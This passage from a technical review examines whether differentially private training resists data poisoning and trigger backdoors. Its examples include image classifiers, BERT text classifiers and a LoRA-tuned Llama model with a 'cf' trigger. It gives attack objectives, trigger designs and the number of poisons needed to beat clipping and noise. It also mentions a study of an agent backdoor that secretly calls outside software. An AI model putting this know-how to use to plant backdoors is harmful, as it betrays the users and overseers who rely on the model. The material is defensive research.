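The protection was much weaker when the attacker could use several poisons against the same target. Again on Purchase-100, clipping alone never brought the attack's success rate below 94%. As Hong and colleagues lowered the clipping norm from 8 to 0.1, the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43, while accuracy fell by about 1%. Smaller norms brought no further benefit. In a separate comparison, attacks on a model with no defence needed 1.79 poisons on average, so the true increase may be closer to threefold than fivefold.

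An 80-fold cut in the clipping norm raised the number of poisons the attacker needed only about fivefold. That is a surprisingly small increase, even allowing for the fact that clipped gradients add up when several poisons fall into the same batch. The likely reason is that a clipping norm of 0.1 also shortens the gradients of clean examples, so each poison's share of the update falls much less than the length of its gradient does.

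Only heavy noise stopped the attack. With C = 4 and σ = 0.4, the success rate against logistic regression fell to 7.14%, and successful attacks needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost 75% of its accuracy. A neural network with σ = 1 resisted every attack but lost 61% of its accuracy. Hong and colleagues note that the noise stays the same size throughout training while gradients shrink as the model learns, so the noise eventually outweighs what the model learns from clean examples. These runs are weak evidence about memorization because a model that has lost most of its accuracy has failed to learn general rules, not just exceptions.

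At moderate privacy settings, the results match the prediction for a repeated exception, so the attack's survival is not evidence that the model has learned a rule.

Another experiment by Hong and colleagues shows the effect of repetition more directly, although its attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. A linear model learned to tell coats from dresses using 10,800 clean pictures and 4,320 poisons. When the poisons were assorted pictures with the wrong label, they lowered accuracy by 2.8% under ordinary training and 1.1% with a clipping norm of 4. A stronger attack, which used 4,320 copies of just three images, lowered accuracy by 17.8% under ordinary training. Clipping did not help, and the drop grew to 21.7% with a clipping norm of 2. Thousands of identical gradients can still control the update after clipping. The two attacks also differed in how carefully the attacker chose the images,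 so repetition may not account for the whole gap.

### Poisons that imitate the target's gradient

The attack by Shafahi and colleagues suits trained models that then learn from a little more data. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on networks trained from scratch. The simplest targeted poison is the target itself with the wrong label, because its gradient would push the network towards the mistake. An attacker who can't control the labels can instead make small changes to correctly labelled images so that their combined gradients push the network the same way.

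Let t be the target and y′ the label the attacker wants it to have. Each poison is an image xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ and a small alteration Δᵢ. The attacker chooses the alterations to minimize

1 − cos(∇L(t, y′), Σᵢ ∇L(xᵢ + Δᵢ, yᵢ))

Here ∇L(x, y) is the gradient of the loss on input x with label y, and cos is the cosine similarity. The expression is zero when the poisons' combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the mislabelled target. The attacker computes it on a separate network already trained on clean data and relies on the match carrying over to the victim's network. Geiping and colleagues prove that if the match holds throughout training and the steps are small enough, each step that reduces the ordinary training loss also moves the network towards the attacker's label.

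On CIFAR-10, the attack altered 500 of the 50,000 training images, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. It succeeded 90% of the time against ResNet-18, a standard image network. Under the same conditions, the method of Shafahi and colleagues succeeded 1.25% of the time.

This attack aims at one input but uses hundreds of records, so the outcome depends on how well the poisons' gradients reinforce one another. The formula constrains only the sum of these gradients, so the individual gradients can be quite different. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) found that only a small number of the poisons made the attack succeed, and that during training their gradients moved closer to the target's gradient while becoming very different from one another. A defence that repeatedly deleted examples with isolated gradients cut the attack's success rate from 45% to 1%.

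Isolated gradients should make the poisons easier for private training to suppress. But *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* also found that the effective poisons did not have unusually high losses. The large gradients that Hong and colleagues observed may therefore not be typical of this attack, and if they aren't, clipping would remove less.

Geiping and colleagues tested their attack against what they call differential privacy. They fixed the clipping norm at 1 and gradually increased the noise. Lowering the attack's success rate below 15% reduced accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. They also described how an attacker who knows the noise level can respond by adding similar noise and clipping while designing the poisons.

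The defence clipped the average gradient of each batch rather than the gradient of each example, so a poisoned example kept its full share of the update. The experiment therefore tested how much noise the attack can survive, but did not test training that limits each record's influence.

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) also clipped whole batches in *DP-InstaHide*, because ResNet-18 uses batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values using averages over the batch. The output for one image then depends on the other images in its batch, so the image has no gradient of its own to clip. With a noise level of 0.01, the gradient-matching attack still succeeded 86.25% of the time in their tests. Readers could easily mistake that figure for a failure of DP-SGD, since the results table uses that name and only the appendix mentions the batch-level clipping.

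### Tests that clip each example

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024) ran a test closer to real DP-SGD in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*. They compared DP-SGD with their own defence, which cleans the training images with an image-generating model. They trained with Opacus, a software library that clips each example's gradient separately, and ran each attack on 100 targets with 500 poisons per target.

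One of the attacks was gradient matching against networks trained from scratch. Another was Bullseye Polytope, which refines the attack by Shafahi and colleagues by surrounding the target with poisons in the network's internal representation. It is used against a pretrained network that is then trained on the poisoned data. The next table compares the results with those from *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* and *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), which mainly presents a defence that trains the network on simulated poisons. All the results are for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the data poisoned.

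| Study | Attack | Clipping | Attack success rate, ordinary → private | Accuracy, ordinary → private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* | Bullseye Polytope | Probably whole batches | 100% → 85% | 92.0% → 69.8% |
| Hong, Carlini and Kurakin | Bullseye Polytope | Each example | 100% → 7% | 93.5% → 93.9% |
| *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* | Gradient matching | Probably whole batches | 45% → 2% | 95.0% → 80.7% |
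| Hong, Carlini and Kurakin | Gradient matching | Each example | 65% → 4% | 92.3% → 76.0% |

The two entries marked "probably" are inferences. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, the private runs took 83 minutes and the ordinary ones took 78. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin say DP-SGD usually makes training about ten times slower, so the five-minute difference suggests that the study did not compute a separate gradient for every example. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* used the same type of network and the same range of noise levels as Borgnia and colleagues.

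Private training appears to have stopped gradient matching completely. A network with 76% accuracy is wrong 24% of the time, and if its errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it will give a target the attacker's label about 2.7% of the time without any attack. Four successes in 100 are consistent with that rate. The same calculation gives 2.1% for the network with 80.7% accuracy, where the observed success rate was 2%.

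It is less clear that the limit on each record was responsible. If the guesses about clipping are right, noise without such a limit worked just as well, with a similar loss of accuracy. The comparison is not quite fair, because the poisons in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* had alterations half as large and were weaker to begin with. Both networks lost at least 14 percentage points of accuracy, so private training suppressed much more than just the poisons.

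The Bullseye Polytope results are better evidence that private training can remove targeted poisons selectively. With per-example clipping, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 7% with no loss of accuracy. Seven successes are more than ordinary errors would produce at 93.9% accuracy, so a few poisons still worked. With what was probably batch clipping, the attack still succeeded 85% of the time, even with enough noise to lower accuracy by 22 points.

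The two studies differ in other ways, including how they retrained the network, so clipping may not explain the whole gap. High accuracy is also less informative for a pretrained network, which can keep much of its earlier skill even if it learns little from private training. A clearer test would check whether the network still learned something new from the same number of unpoisoned records.

The formal guarantee cannot explain this success. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin trained with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, a very large δ for a data set of 50,000 records. By the group privacy formula, the guarantee no longer restricts anything once the attacker changes four records, and these attackers changed 500.

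## Does private training stop backdoors set off by a shared trigger?

If the many examples that teach a trigger backdoor reinforce one another, private training should be less effective against them than against a single targeted poison. Published results are mixed. In some experiments, the backdoor disappeared almost completely with little loss of accuracy. In others, it survived, and in one of these it worked more often after training with clipping and noise than after ordinary training.

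### Handwritten digits

Du and colleagues report the most complete protection. They trained a small image network on the MNIST digits. To poison an image, they reversed four pixels in its bottom right corner and changed its label to the next digit, with 9 becoming 0. The network made 60 passes through the data in batches of 200. The learning rate, which scales each parameter update, was 0.15. The table compares ordinary training with training that clipped each example's gradient to a length of 1 and added no noise.

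| Poisoned images | Attack success rate, ordinary → clipped | Accuracy, ordinary → clipped |
|---|---|---|
| 300 (0.5%) | 47.85% → 0.23% | 98.93% → 97.66% |
| 600 (1%) | 97.12% → 0.35% | 98.95% → 97.84% |
| 3,000 (5%) | 98.10% → 0.30% | 99.11% → 97.46% |

Noise made little difference. The backdoor's success rate stayed below 0.5% at every noise multiplier from 0.005 to 0.5 and every clipping norm from 0.5 to 3. Du and colleagues give no ε for these runs, and clipping without noise has no finite ε.

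The clipped network also failed to fit the poisoned images. Du and colleagues measured the chance that a random poisoned image has a higher loss than a random clean one. With 3,000 poisons, this chance was 79% after ordinary training and 99.8% after clipped training. Clipping therefore prevented the network from learning the poisons, either as 3,000 exceptions or as one rule. The result does not show which of the two the ordinary network had learned.

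Du and colleagues explain the protection with a theorem about outliers. Let h* be the model with the lowest expected loss on clean data, with losses scaled to run from 0 to 1. An example is an outlier if the loss of h* on it exceeds the average loss of h* on clean data by at least T. A marked 3 with the label "4" qualifies, because a good digit classifier would call it a 3. Now train a private learner on n clean examples and c outliers. With probability at least 1 − γ, its expected loss on an outlier exceeds its expected loss on clean data by at least

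T − 2 · [ξ + (e^ε − 1 + δ) · √(n/2 · ln(2/γ)) + e^(cε) − 1 + c · e^(cε) · δ]

Here ξ bounds how far the private learner's expected loss can be from that of h*. ξ grows as ε shrinks, because stronger privacy requires more noise. The number of outliers appears in the exponent together with ε, as in group privacy, so more outliers require a smaller ε.

The theorem cannot explain the experimental results. Since T is at most 1, the bound is informative only if the expression in brackets is below one half. With 300 outliers, that requires an ε below about 0.0014, and with 3,000, an ε below 0.00014. Even for a single outlier among 60,000 images, the square-root term requires an ε of about 0.0015 or less when γ is 0.05. The ε values used for private neural networks are usually hundreds of times larger, and the runs in the table had no finite ε.

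Another experiment by Du and colleagues suggests that clipping does not suppress every minority of this size. They mixed pictures of the letters A to J with the digits and trained a network to compress and reconstruct each picture. A network that learns only digits should reconstruct letters badly, so they scored how well the reconstruction error picked out the letters, out of 100. When letters made up 5% of the data, the score was 84.3 after ordinary training, 83.9 with clipping alone, and 96.8 with clipping and a noise multiplier of 5. Clipping alone did nothing to stop this network from learning 3,000 letters, although it completely stopped the other network from learning 3,000 poisoned digits. The tasks are different, but the contrast suggests that something about the backdoor made it easy for clipping to suppress.

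### Photographs from one class

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, found that the protection from private training depended on how many images carried the trigger. They used a network already trained on ImageNet as a feature extractor and trained new final layers on CIFAR-10. The attacker chose a source class and a target class, pasted a 4 × 4 pixel patch into the corner of some source images, and gave those images the target label. The attack success rate was the share of new source-class images with the patch that the model assigned to the target class. When half of the source class carried the patch (2,500 of the 50,000 training images), ordinary training gave an attack success rate of 98.1% and an accuracy of 91.24%.

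At ε = 1, DP-SGD stopped the attack when the attacker poisoned at most 10% of the source class, which is 500 images. Accuracy fell by about 10%. As the attacker poisoned more of the class, the success rate rose again, while accuracy hardly changed. Razmi and colleagues also found that, with 10% of the class poisoned, the largest ε at which DP-SGD kept the success rate at or below 1% was 2. At that setting, accuracy was 88.67%, less than three points below the undefended model's.

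The formal guarantee is not the reason, since at ε = 1 it runs out at 13 poisoned records.

More noise lowered both the success rate and the accuracy, but the balance between them depended on the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter steps. Razmi and colleagues compared ordinary SGD at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 with RMSProp, which adapts the step size for each parameter. Unlike the other combinations, a learning rate of 0.01 with a noise multiplier of 5.6 and a small clipping norm seemed to produce a model that kept the trigger but failed to learn ordinary images. Razmi and colleagues speculate, without having tested it, that the updates were too weak and noisy for the model to learn ordinary photographs, but that it could still learn the trigger because the trigger is striking and always the same. If they are right, the trigger was easier to learn than the real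 task, as one would expect of a shared pattern but not of hundreds of separate exceptions.

In Razmi and colleagues' training curves without noise, the loss on poisoned images dropped below the loss on clean images within the first few passes through the data, so the network learned the backdoor faster than the real classes. At ε = 1, the poisoned images had the higher loss. Razmi and colleagues observe that DP-SGD resists the poisoned images early in training and suggest stopping before the model overfits to them. Part of the protection may therefore be a delay, in which case the measured success rate would depend on when training ends.

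The appendix lists RMSProp with a learning rate of 0.001 as the training set-up for DP-SGD on CIFAR-10, but SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 as the best setting. It is therefore unclear which optimizer produced the results at ε = 1, which matters because the optimizer affected the outcome.

### Privacy without clipped gradients

Razmi and colleagues also tested three private methods that neither clip gradients nor add noise to them. Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) divides the private data among many "teacher" models, which vote on the labels of a separate set of images. The algorithm adds noise to the votes, and a "student" model trains on the winning labels. In this experiment, 200 teachers shared 40,000 images, or 200 each, and the student could use up to 10,000 more. When half of the source class was poisoned, each teacher had about ten poisoned images if they were spread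 evenly.

PATE gave its best results with no noise, and therefore with no privacy guarantee. Those results depended on a voting threshold, set at 180 on CIFAR-10. The student trained only on images whose leading label passed the threshold, which filtered out many images with the trigger because the teachers disagreed about them. To vote for the attacker's label on an image it has never seen, a teacher must have learned something general about the trigger. The disagreement suggests that about ten examples were often too few for a teacher to learn this.

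The other two methods protect only the labels. One of them, LP-2ST, uses randomized response, which keeps each label with a certain probability and otherwise replaces it with a random one. With ten classes and ε = 1, plain randomized response would keep a label 23% of the time. To lose less information, LP-2ST first trains a model on part of the data. For the rest of the data, it allows only that model's most likely labels as replacements. With half of the source class poisoned and ε = 1, the attack success rate was 39% and accuracy was 78%.

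Razmi and colleagues suggest that the method helps because a poisoned photograph still looks like its real class, so the first model's top two predictions are probably the real label and the attacker's. If the replacement label must be one of these two, randomized response at ε = 1 restores the real label 27% of the time.

The third method, ALIBI, adds random noise to every label and then estimates the original label during training. When half of the source class was poisoned, its accuracy and attack success rate fell together. When 10% was poisoned, it held the success rate to 1% or less at ε = 2 with an accuracy of 89.53%, slightly better than DP-SGD, although their ε values are not comparable because ALIBI's covers only labels. Unlike DP-SGD, ALIBI does not limit any example's gradient. The backdoor at this poison share was therefore weak enough for quite different disturbances to remove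 it, so its failure under DP-SGD is not specific evidence that the network had stored the images individually.

### Text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of some training texts and changed their labels from one chosen class to another. They relabeled 100 negative reviews as positive in IMDb (25,000 film reviews), 500 descriptions of companies as educational institutions in DBpedia (560,000 descriptions of Wikipedia entries), and 25 questions about places as questions about numbers in TREC (5,452 short questions).

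The next table shows results for BERT, a language model with 109 million parameters, when Xu and colleagues clipped gradients but added no noise. Each cell gives the attack success rate, followed by accuracy in brackets. The success rate can be slightly negative because Xu and colleagues subtracted the rate at which the same texts received the attacker's label without the trigger.

| Clipping norm | IMDb | DBpedia | TREC |
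|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.7% (88.2%) | 75.1% (95.6%) | 100% (95.8%) |
| 10⁻⁴ | 50.1% (87.4%) | 99.4% (99.3%) | 100% (96.4%) |
| 10⁻⁵ | −0.9% (84.8%) | −0.2% (99.2%) | 100% (95.4%) |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2.9% (80.8%) | −0.1% (99.0%) | 95.0% (92.8%) |
| 10⁻⁷ | −1.4% (50.3%) | −0.2% (98.8%) | 16.0% (62.0%) |

On DBpedia, the backdoor worked almost perfectly at one setting and not at all at the next, while accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. This is as selective as any result on triggers. The undefended run looks like an outlier, since its accuracy was almost four points below that of mildly clipped runs. IMDb showed the same pattern with a larger loss of accuracy. On TREC, the backdoor survived every setting except those that ruined the classifier.

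Adding noise without clipping gave similar results. A noise multiplier of 0.01 reduced the backdoor's success rate to 4.3% on IMDb and 0% on DBpedia, with little change in accuracy. On TREC, a multiplier of 0.5 left the success rate at 72.8%, even though accuracy fell to 81.2%. Combining clipping and noise worked better than either alone. On DBpedia, a clipping norm of 10⁻³ and a noise multiplier of 0.005 each left the success rate above 99%, but together they reduced it to 44.5%. Even on TREC, a combination reduced the success rate to 30.8% with an accuracy of 87.4%. Xu and colleagues report no ε, and noise multipliers this small would give very little privacy.

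They trained until accuracy stopped improving, which for BERT meant two passes through the data without improvement. If private training mostly delays a backdoor, as the curves from Razmi and colleagues suggest, this rule could end training before the backdoor appears. Longer runs would show whether private training had prevented the backdoor or only delayed it.

Xu and colleagues also attacked a much simpler classifier, which represents a text by the vectors of its individual words and ignores their order, so it has little ability to store whole reviews. The obvious way for it to learn this backdoor is as a rule that ties the words "differential" and "privacy" to the attacker's label. On DBpedia, private training with a noise multiplier of 0.005 cut the attack success rate from 90.9% to 1.4%, while accuracy fell from 98.4% to 97.1%. Private training can evidently remove a rule when few examples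 teach it, so the disappearance of a backdoor does not prove that the model had memorized the poisoned data.

The choice of trigger also made a difference. In a second set of attacks, Xu and colleagues searched for three words that would most disturb an already trained model and used those as the trigger, with the same number of poisons. For a convolutional network on DBpedia, which looks for short patterns of words, the search produced ".638 rijksmonument backlots". At a clipping norm of 10⁻⁵, this trigger still worked 98.6% of the time, compared with 0.2% for "differential privacy". On IMDb the order was the other way round, with 17.5% for the computed trigger and 51.6% for the phrase. (These figures come from the appendix. For the phrase on DBpedia, the main text gives 0.8% at a norm of 10⁻⁴, where the appendix has 98.8%.)

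### Negative results from weaker tests

The clearest negative result comes from a baseline in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, which trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with a 4 × 4 patch in the corner of 5% of the training images. The paper tested two patches, a random checkerboard and a small Firefox logo. The table gives averages over 20 trials, with standard errors for the success rates.

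| Patch | Attack success rate, ordinary → "DP-SGD" | Accuracy, ordinary → "DP-SGD" |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 69.9% (± 4.5) → 50.2% (± 9.4) | 91.8% → 69.3% |
| Logo | 79.7% (± 4.5) → 94.4% (± 3.5) | 91.7% → 69.2% |

The defence made the checkerboard trigger less successful, though the uncertainty is large, and made the logo trigger more successful. The logo result resembles the odd setting in Razmi and colleagues' experiments, in which a model learned the trigger better than ordinary images. But the defence clipped the average gradient of each batch, here to a length of 0.1, so it was not real DP-SGD.

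The attack also differed in that the attacker patched images that already belonged to the target class and left their labels alone. A patched cat image labelled "cat" does not contradict anything the network has learned, so its loss and gradient should be small once the network recognizes cats. It would not count as an outlier under Du and colleagues' definition either. Even proper clipping might have little effect on such an image, because its gradient may already be shorter than the limit.

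Razmi and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues for an unpromising result on backdoors, but that study did not test DP-SGD against a trigger. In the DP-InstaHide paper, Borgnia and colleagues studied both trigger backdoors and targeted poisons, but they tried their version of DP-SGD only on the targeted poisons. The same is true of the earlier *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020).

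The trigger experiments in the DP-InstaHide paper bear on the question indirectly. They tested mixup, a defence that dilutes each record by training the network on averages of two images and their labels. When 10% of the target class (500 images) carried a patch, mixup reduced the attack success rate from 45.6% to 23.9%. When the whole class (5,000 images) carried it, mixup didn't help, and the rate was 98.3% without it and 99.8% with it. DP-SGD similarly became less effective when Razmi and colleagues poisoned more of a class, but this is only an analogy because mixup without added noise gives no privacy guarantee.

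### Which differences could explain the disagreement?

The next table sets out the main designs. The shares for IMDb and TREC use the usual class sizes of those data sets.

| Experiment | Poisoned records | Share of the affected class | Label change | What the training adjusts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, MNIST | 3,000 | 5% of every class | Each digit to the next | Whole network | Backdoor gone |
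| Razmi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Up to 500 | Up to 10% | One class to another | Final layers | Backdoor gone at ε = 1 |
| Razmi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Up to 2,500 or more | 50% or more | One class to another | Final layers | Backdoor recovers at ε = 1 |
| Xu and colleagues, IMDb | 100 | About 1% | One class to another | Whole network | Backdoor gone |
| Xu and colleagues, DBpedia | 500 | About 1% | One class to another | Whole network | Backdoor gone |
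| Xu and colleagues, TREC | 25 | About 3% | One class to another | Whole network | Backdoor mostly survives |
| *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 50% | None | Whole network | Backdoor survives |

Du and colleagues' result conflicts less with the others than one might expect from its 3,000 poisoned images. Their attack is in effect ten attacks, one for each pair of neighbouring digits, which share a marker and have only about 300 examples each. In each class, 5% of the images are poisoned, which is within the range where Razmi and colleagues found that the attack failed. Du and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor comes back with a larger share.

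The rule that changes each digit to the next is also unusually hard to learn. Suppose the network already recognizes clean digits. A marked 3 labelled "4" pushes the output for "4" up and the output for "3" down, while a marked 4 labelled "5" pushes "5" up and "4" down. Across all ten digits, each output gets one push up and one push down, and these cancel if the digits are equally common. Linking the marker directly to a label therefore doesn't help, and the network has to combine the marker with the shape of the digit. When all the poisoned images come from one class and are labelled as one other class, the pushes add up instead of cancelling.

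Results from ordinary training give this explanation some support. Du and colleagues' attack used 300 poisoned digits and succeeded less than half the time even without a defence, whereas Waheed and colleagues' attack was nearly perfect with 67 poisoned reviews. But the two experiments differ in almost every other way. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would keep the marker, the images and the poison count the same and change only the labels.

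Of these differences, poison share has the best evidence, because Razmi and colleagues varied it while holding ε at 1. But it does not explain TREC, where a backdoor from 25 poisoned questions survived clipping that eliminated one from 500 poisoned descriptions on DBpedia. Xu and colleagues suggest that text length is the reason. The trigger adds two words, which make up a far larger part of a question averaging 11 words than of a review averaging 292. This is plausible, but they did not vary the length of the trigger or of the texts. The effect of image trigger size is also untested. Du and colleagues changed four pixels and Razmi and colleagues sixteen, and neither tried other sizes under private training.

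Two comparisons tested the effect of the trigger's appearance. The checkerboard and the logo were the same size and in the same place, but the defence weakened one and strengthened the other. Xu and colleagues' computed triggers also changed the result, in opposite directions on two data sets. Both comparisons show that the same number of poisons can lead to very different outcomes, but neither identifies which property of a trigger makes it hard to remove.

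Training only the final layers could affect the results because the network cannot learn new features to detect the trigger and must rely on how the patch changes the existing ones. Razmi and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST from scratch and found similar trends, so fixed features probably don't explain why their backdoor returned when a high share of the data was poisoned. However, they did not compare the two kinds of training on the same images.

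In the one study that varied the learning rate, it mattered only in combination with heavy noise and a small clipping norm. Du and colleagues used a single rate for all their runs. Clipping limits the length of each step and the learning rate scales it, so a different rate could change how much of the backdoor the network learns before training ends.

Lost accuracy alone does not explain the pattern. If private training worked only by damaging the model, backdoors should have weakened most where accuracy fell most. Instead, the DBpedia backdoor disappeared with almost no loss of accuracy, and the logo backdoor grew stronger while accuracy fell by 22 points. The logo backdoor may have strengthened because of batch-level clipping, correctly labelled poisons, or the logo's appearance. Repeating the experiment with each example's gradient clipped separately would isolate the effect of batch-level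 clipping.

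## How does the result depend on the number of poisoned examples?

Razmi and colleagues planted a CIFAR-10 backdoor that failed under private training when 500 images carried the trigger but worked when thousands did. Few other studies varied the number of poisoned examples widely at a fixed privacy budget. The main exception is an experiment that Waheed and colleagues added to *AMULET* in September 2026, which used film reviews with the trigger "cf" and varied the number of poisoned examples from 6 to 3,367.

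### From six poisoned reviews to 3,367

Waheed and colleagues adapted Llama-3.2-3B to the reviews with LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged. For each number of poisoned examples, they trained the model five times normally, five times with DP-SGD at ε = 1, and five times with DP-SGD at ε = 8. The table gives the averages. The rates for normal training differ slightly from those given earlier because they come from separate runs. A model trained normally on unpoisoned reviews was 95.8% accurate.

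| Poisoned records | Share of the data | Success, ordinary training | Success, ε = 8 | Success, ε = 1 | Accuracy, ε = 8 | Accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.01% | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% | 94.4% | 90.3% |
| 67 | 0.1% | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% | 94.2% | 90.1% |
| 673 | 1% | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% | 94.1% | 89.5% |
| 3,367 | 5% | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% | 93.8% | 88.1% |

With 67 poisons, DP-SGD removed a backdoor that otherwise worked almost every time, and at ε = 8 accuracy fell by only about 1.5 percentage points. With 3,367 poisons, DP-SGD made almost no difference. Waheed and colleagues point out that testing at a single poison count would therefore overestimate or underestimate the defence's effectiveness. This alone could explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies.

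At ε = 1, the private model gets about one clean review in ten wrong, so a success rate of 2% leaves no sign of a backdoor. (For the rate to be that low, most of the model's ordinary errors must go the other way, towards the label the attacker did not want.)

Under ordinary training, the attack needed between 6 and 67 poisoned examples to succeed 50% of the time. Under private training, it needed close to 673, or roughly ten to a hundred times as many. The experiment can't narrow this range because it included no counts between 6 and 67, or between 67 and 673.

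The 50% rate at 673 poisons is an average over five runs with a standard error of 4.8 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 points across runs. The spread would be far larger if the backdoor had worked perfectly in some runs and failed completely in others. Each model must therefore have assigned the attacker's label to roughly half of the new reviews containing the trigger "cf", perhaps because the link between the trigger and the label was too weak to outweigh strongly worded text.

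Ordinary training can behave differently near the threshold. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 ordinary fine-tuning runs testing a backdoor that makes an AI agent secretly call outside software. The number of poisoned examples determined whether a run acquired the backdoor, but not how strong the backdoor was in the runs that did.

Waheed and colleagues connect their results with group privacy, but its guarantee is too weak to explain them. At ε = 8, the guarantee doesn't rule out a successful attack with even one poisoned example, but 67 poisoned examples failed.

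Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 67 to 673 raised the success rate by about 50 points at both privacy budgets, ε = 8 and ε = 1. The budget mattered little. With 673 poisoned examples, the success rates at the two budgets differed by 4.5 points, which is less than the standard error of that difference.

### Pull against noise

Poisoned examples with aligned gradients can outweigh the noise over a whole training run. Suppose that k poisoned examples have gradients in exactly the same direction, each at least as long as the clipping norm C. If each example enters a batch with probability q, an average batch contains qk poisoned examples, which shift the gradient sum by qkC after clipping. Over T steps, the total shift is qkTC.

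The noise in that direction has a standard deviation of σC at each step. It pushes one way as often as the other, so much of it cancels, and after T steps its standard deviation has grown only to σC√T. The pull of the poisons relative to the noise is therefore

qkTC / (σC√T) = qk√T / σ

Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles (2022), in *TAN Without a Burn*, derive the same ratio for a single record, apart from a constant factor.

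Waheed and colleagues do not report their batch size, number of steps, noise multiplier or clipping norm, so the ratio for their experiment is unknown. With q = 0.01, T = 1,000 and σ = 1, for example, the ratio would be 0.3 for one poison, 1.9 for six, 21 for 67 and 213 for 673. The noise would easily hide a single poison but not 67 perfectly aligned ones, whose combined pull would be 21 times the noise's standard deviation.

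Other settings lead to much the same conclusion. Sander and colleagues found that when σ is above about 2, ε depends almost entirely on the ratio for one record. If r = q√T/σ, their approximation becomes

ε ≈ r²/2 + r√(2 ln(1/δ))

For the example from Abadi and colleagues with 10,000 steps and σ = 4, this gives an ε of 1.23, close to the 1.26 from the full calculation. Solving for r with δ = 0.00001 gives about 0.20 at ε = 1 and 1.45 at ε = 8. So 67 aligned poisons would have a pull of about 14 times the noise at ε = 1 and 97 times at ε = 8, regardless of the batch size and number of steps.

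These figures suggest that noise was not the main obstacle in the review experiment. By the same approximation, the pull of 673 poisons at ε = 1 is about 137 times the noise, which is not much more than the ratio of 97 for 67 poisons at ε = 8. Yet the success rates were 50.2% and 3.6%. If the ratio of pull to noise decided the outcome, the two rates should have been closer.

The comparison fails if Waheed and colleagues used a small noise multiplier. According to *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), a single number can approximately describe the privacy of a DP-SGD run:

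q√(T(e^(1/σ²) − 1))

A larger number means weaker privacy. When σ is large, the formula nearly equals q√T/σ, but as σ shrinks it grows much faster than q√T/σ does. Halving σ from 1 to 0.5 doubles a record's influence relative to the noise but makes this number 5.6 times as large. This is because the guarantee has to hold even against an observer who watches every training step. With little noise, such an observer can recognize a record from one appearance in a batch, although the finished model may hardly have changed.

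A fine-tuning run with small batches can meet both privacy budgets, ε = 1 and ε = 8, with σ below 1. The noise might then differ by only about a factor of two, which would help explain the similar success rates. But accuracy differed by more than four points between the budgets, so the difference in noise was large enough to affect the real task. Reporting σ would show how large that difference was.

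### What else holds the poisons back?

Real poisons do not align perfectly. Suppose the attacker's label is "positive" and a poisoned review calls a film "lifeless". Part of the gradient strengthens the link from "cf" to "positive". Another part makes "lifeless" seem less negative, which does nothing for the trigger and differs from review to review. Clipping limits the total length, so both parts have to share it. If a fraction a of each clipped gradient points in the shared direction, the pull against the noise falls to

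a · qk√T / σ

With a = 0.1 in the earlier illustration, the ratio is 2.1 for 67 poisoned examples and 21 for 673. This value of a is invented, but the example shows how poor alignment could make a backdoor fail at 67 poisoned examples and start working at several hundred.

Clean examples also counteract the poisons. When a poisoned review makes "lifeless" seem less negative, thousands of clean reviews push the other way. They should interfere less with learning the trigger, since few of them contain "cf". But the model has to store the trigger's effect in the same small set of LoRA parameters it uses for every other review, and clean examples keep changing those parameters.

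Jagielski and colleagues showed that a poison's effect depends on the direction in which it pushes the model. An ordinary backdoor with a patch in the corner of an image tends to push the model in directions where clean data already cause a lot of variation, so it needs large gradients to have a noticeable effect. They instead found the direction in which the training inputs vary least, built one input along it, gave it the label to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and inserted k copies. These poisons had more effect under clipping because a modest push is more noticeable where clean data cause little variation. The number of poisons an attacker needs therefore depends on the kind of poison, so a count measured with one trigger may be far off for another.

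The ratio also leaves out the distance that the parameters have to move, even without noise, before "cf" can outweigh the rest of a review. Under ordinary training, a poison that the model gets badly wrong has a large gradient and can move the parameters much of that distance in a few appearances. Under DP-SGD, clipping limits each poison's contribution to C per appearance, so the distance that k poisons can move the parameters by the end of training grows with k, however small the noise. This would make the threshold depend strongly on the number of poisons and weakly on ε, as in the review experiment, provided that the clipping norm, learning rate and number of steps were the same at both budgets.

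A theoretical model by Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, also contains one condition that depends on ε and one that does not. Each input in their model has two parts: a feature that determines the label, and a random remainder that is different for every example. A small two-layer network trains on n such examples with noise added to each update. Let s be the length of the feature divided by the length of the remainder, and let w be a constant greater than 2 that depends on the network's design. Apart from logarithmic factors, the network learns the feature if both of these quantities are large enough:

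s · n · ε and s^w · n

A weaker feature requires more examples under either condition. When the first condition is the harder one to meet, cutting ε from 8 to 1 also requires eight times as many examples. In Waheed and colleagues' results, the change in privacy budget had a much smaller effect. If the theory applies to backdoors at all, the mismatch is probably because either the second condition was harder to meet or clipping, which Ding and colleagues leave out, changed the result.

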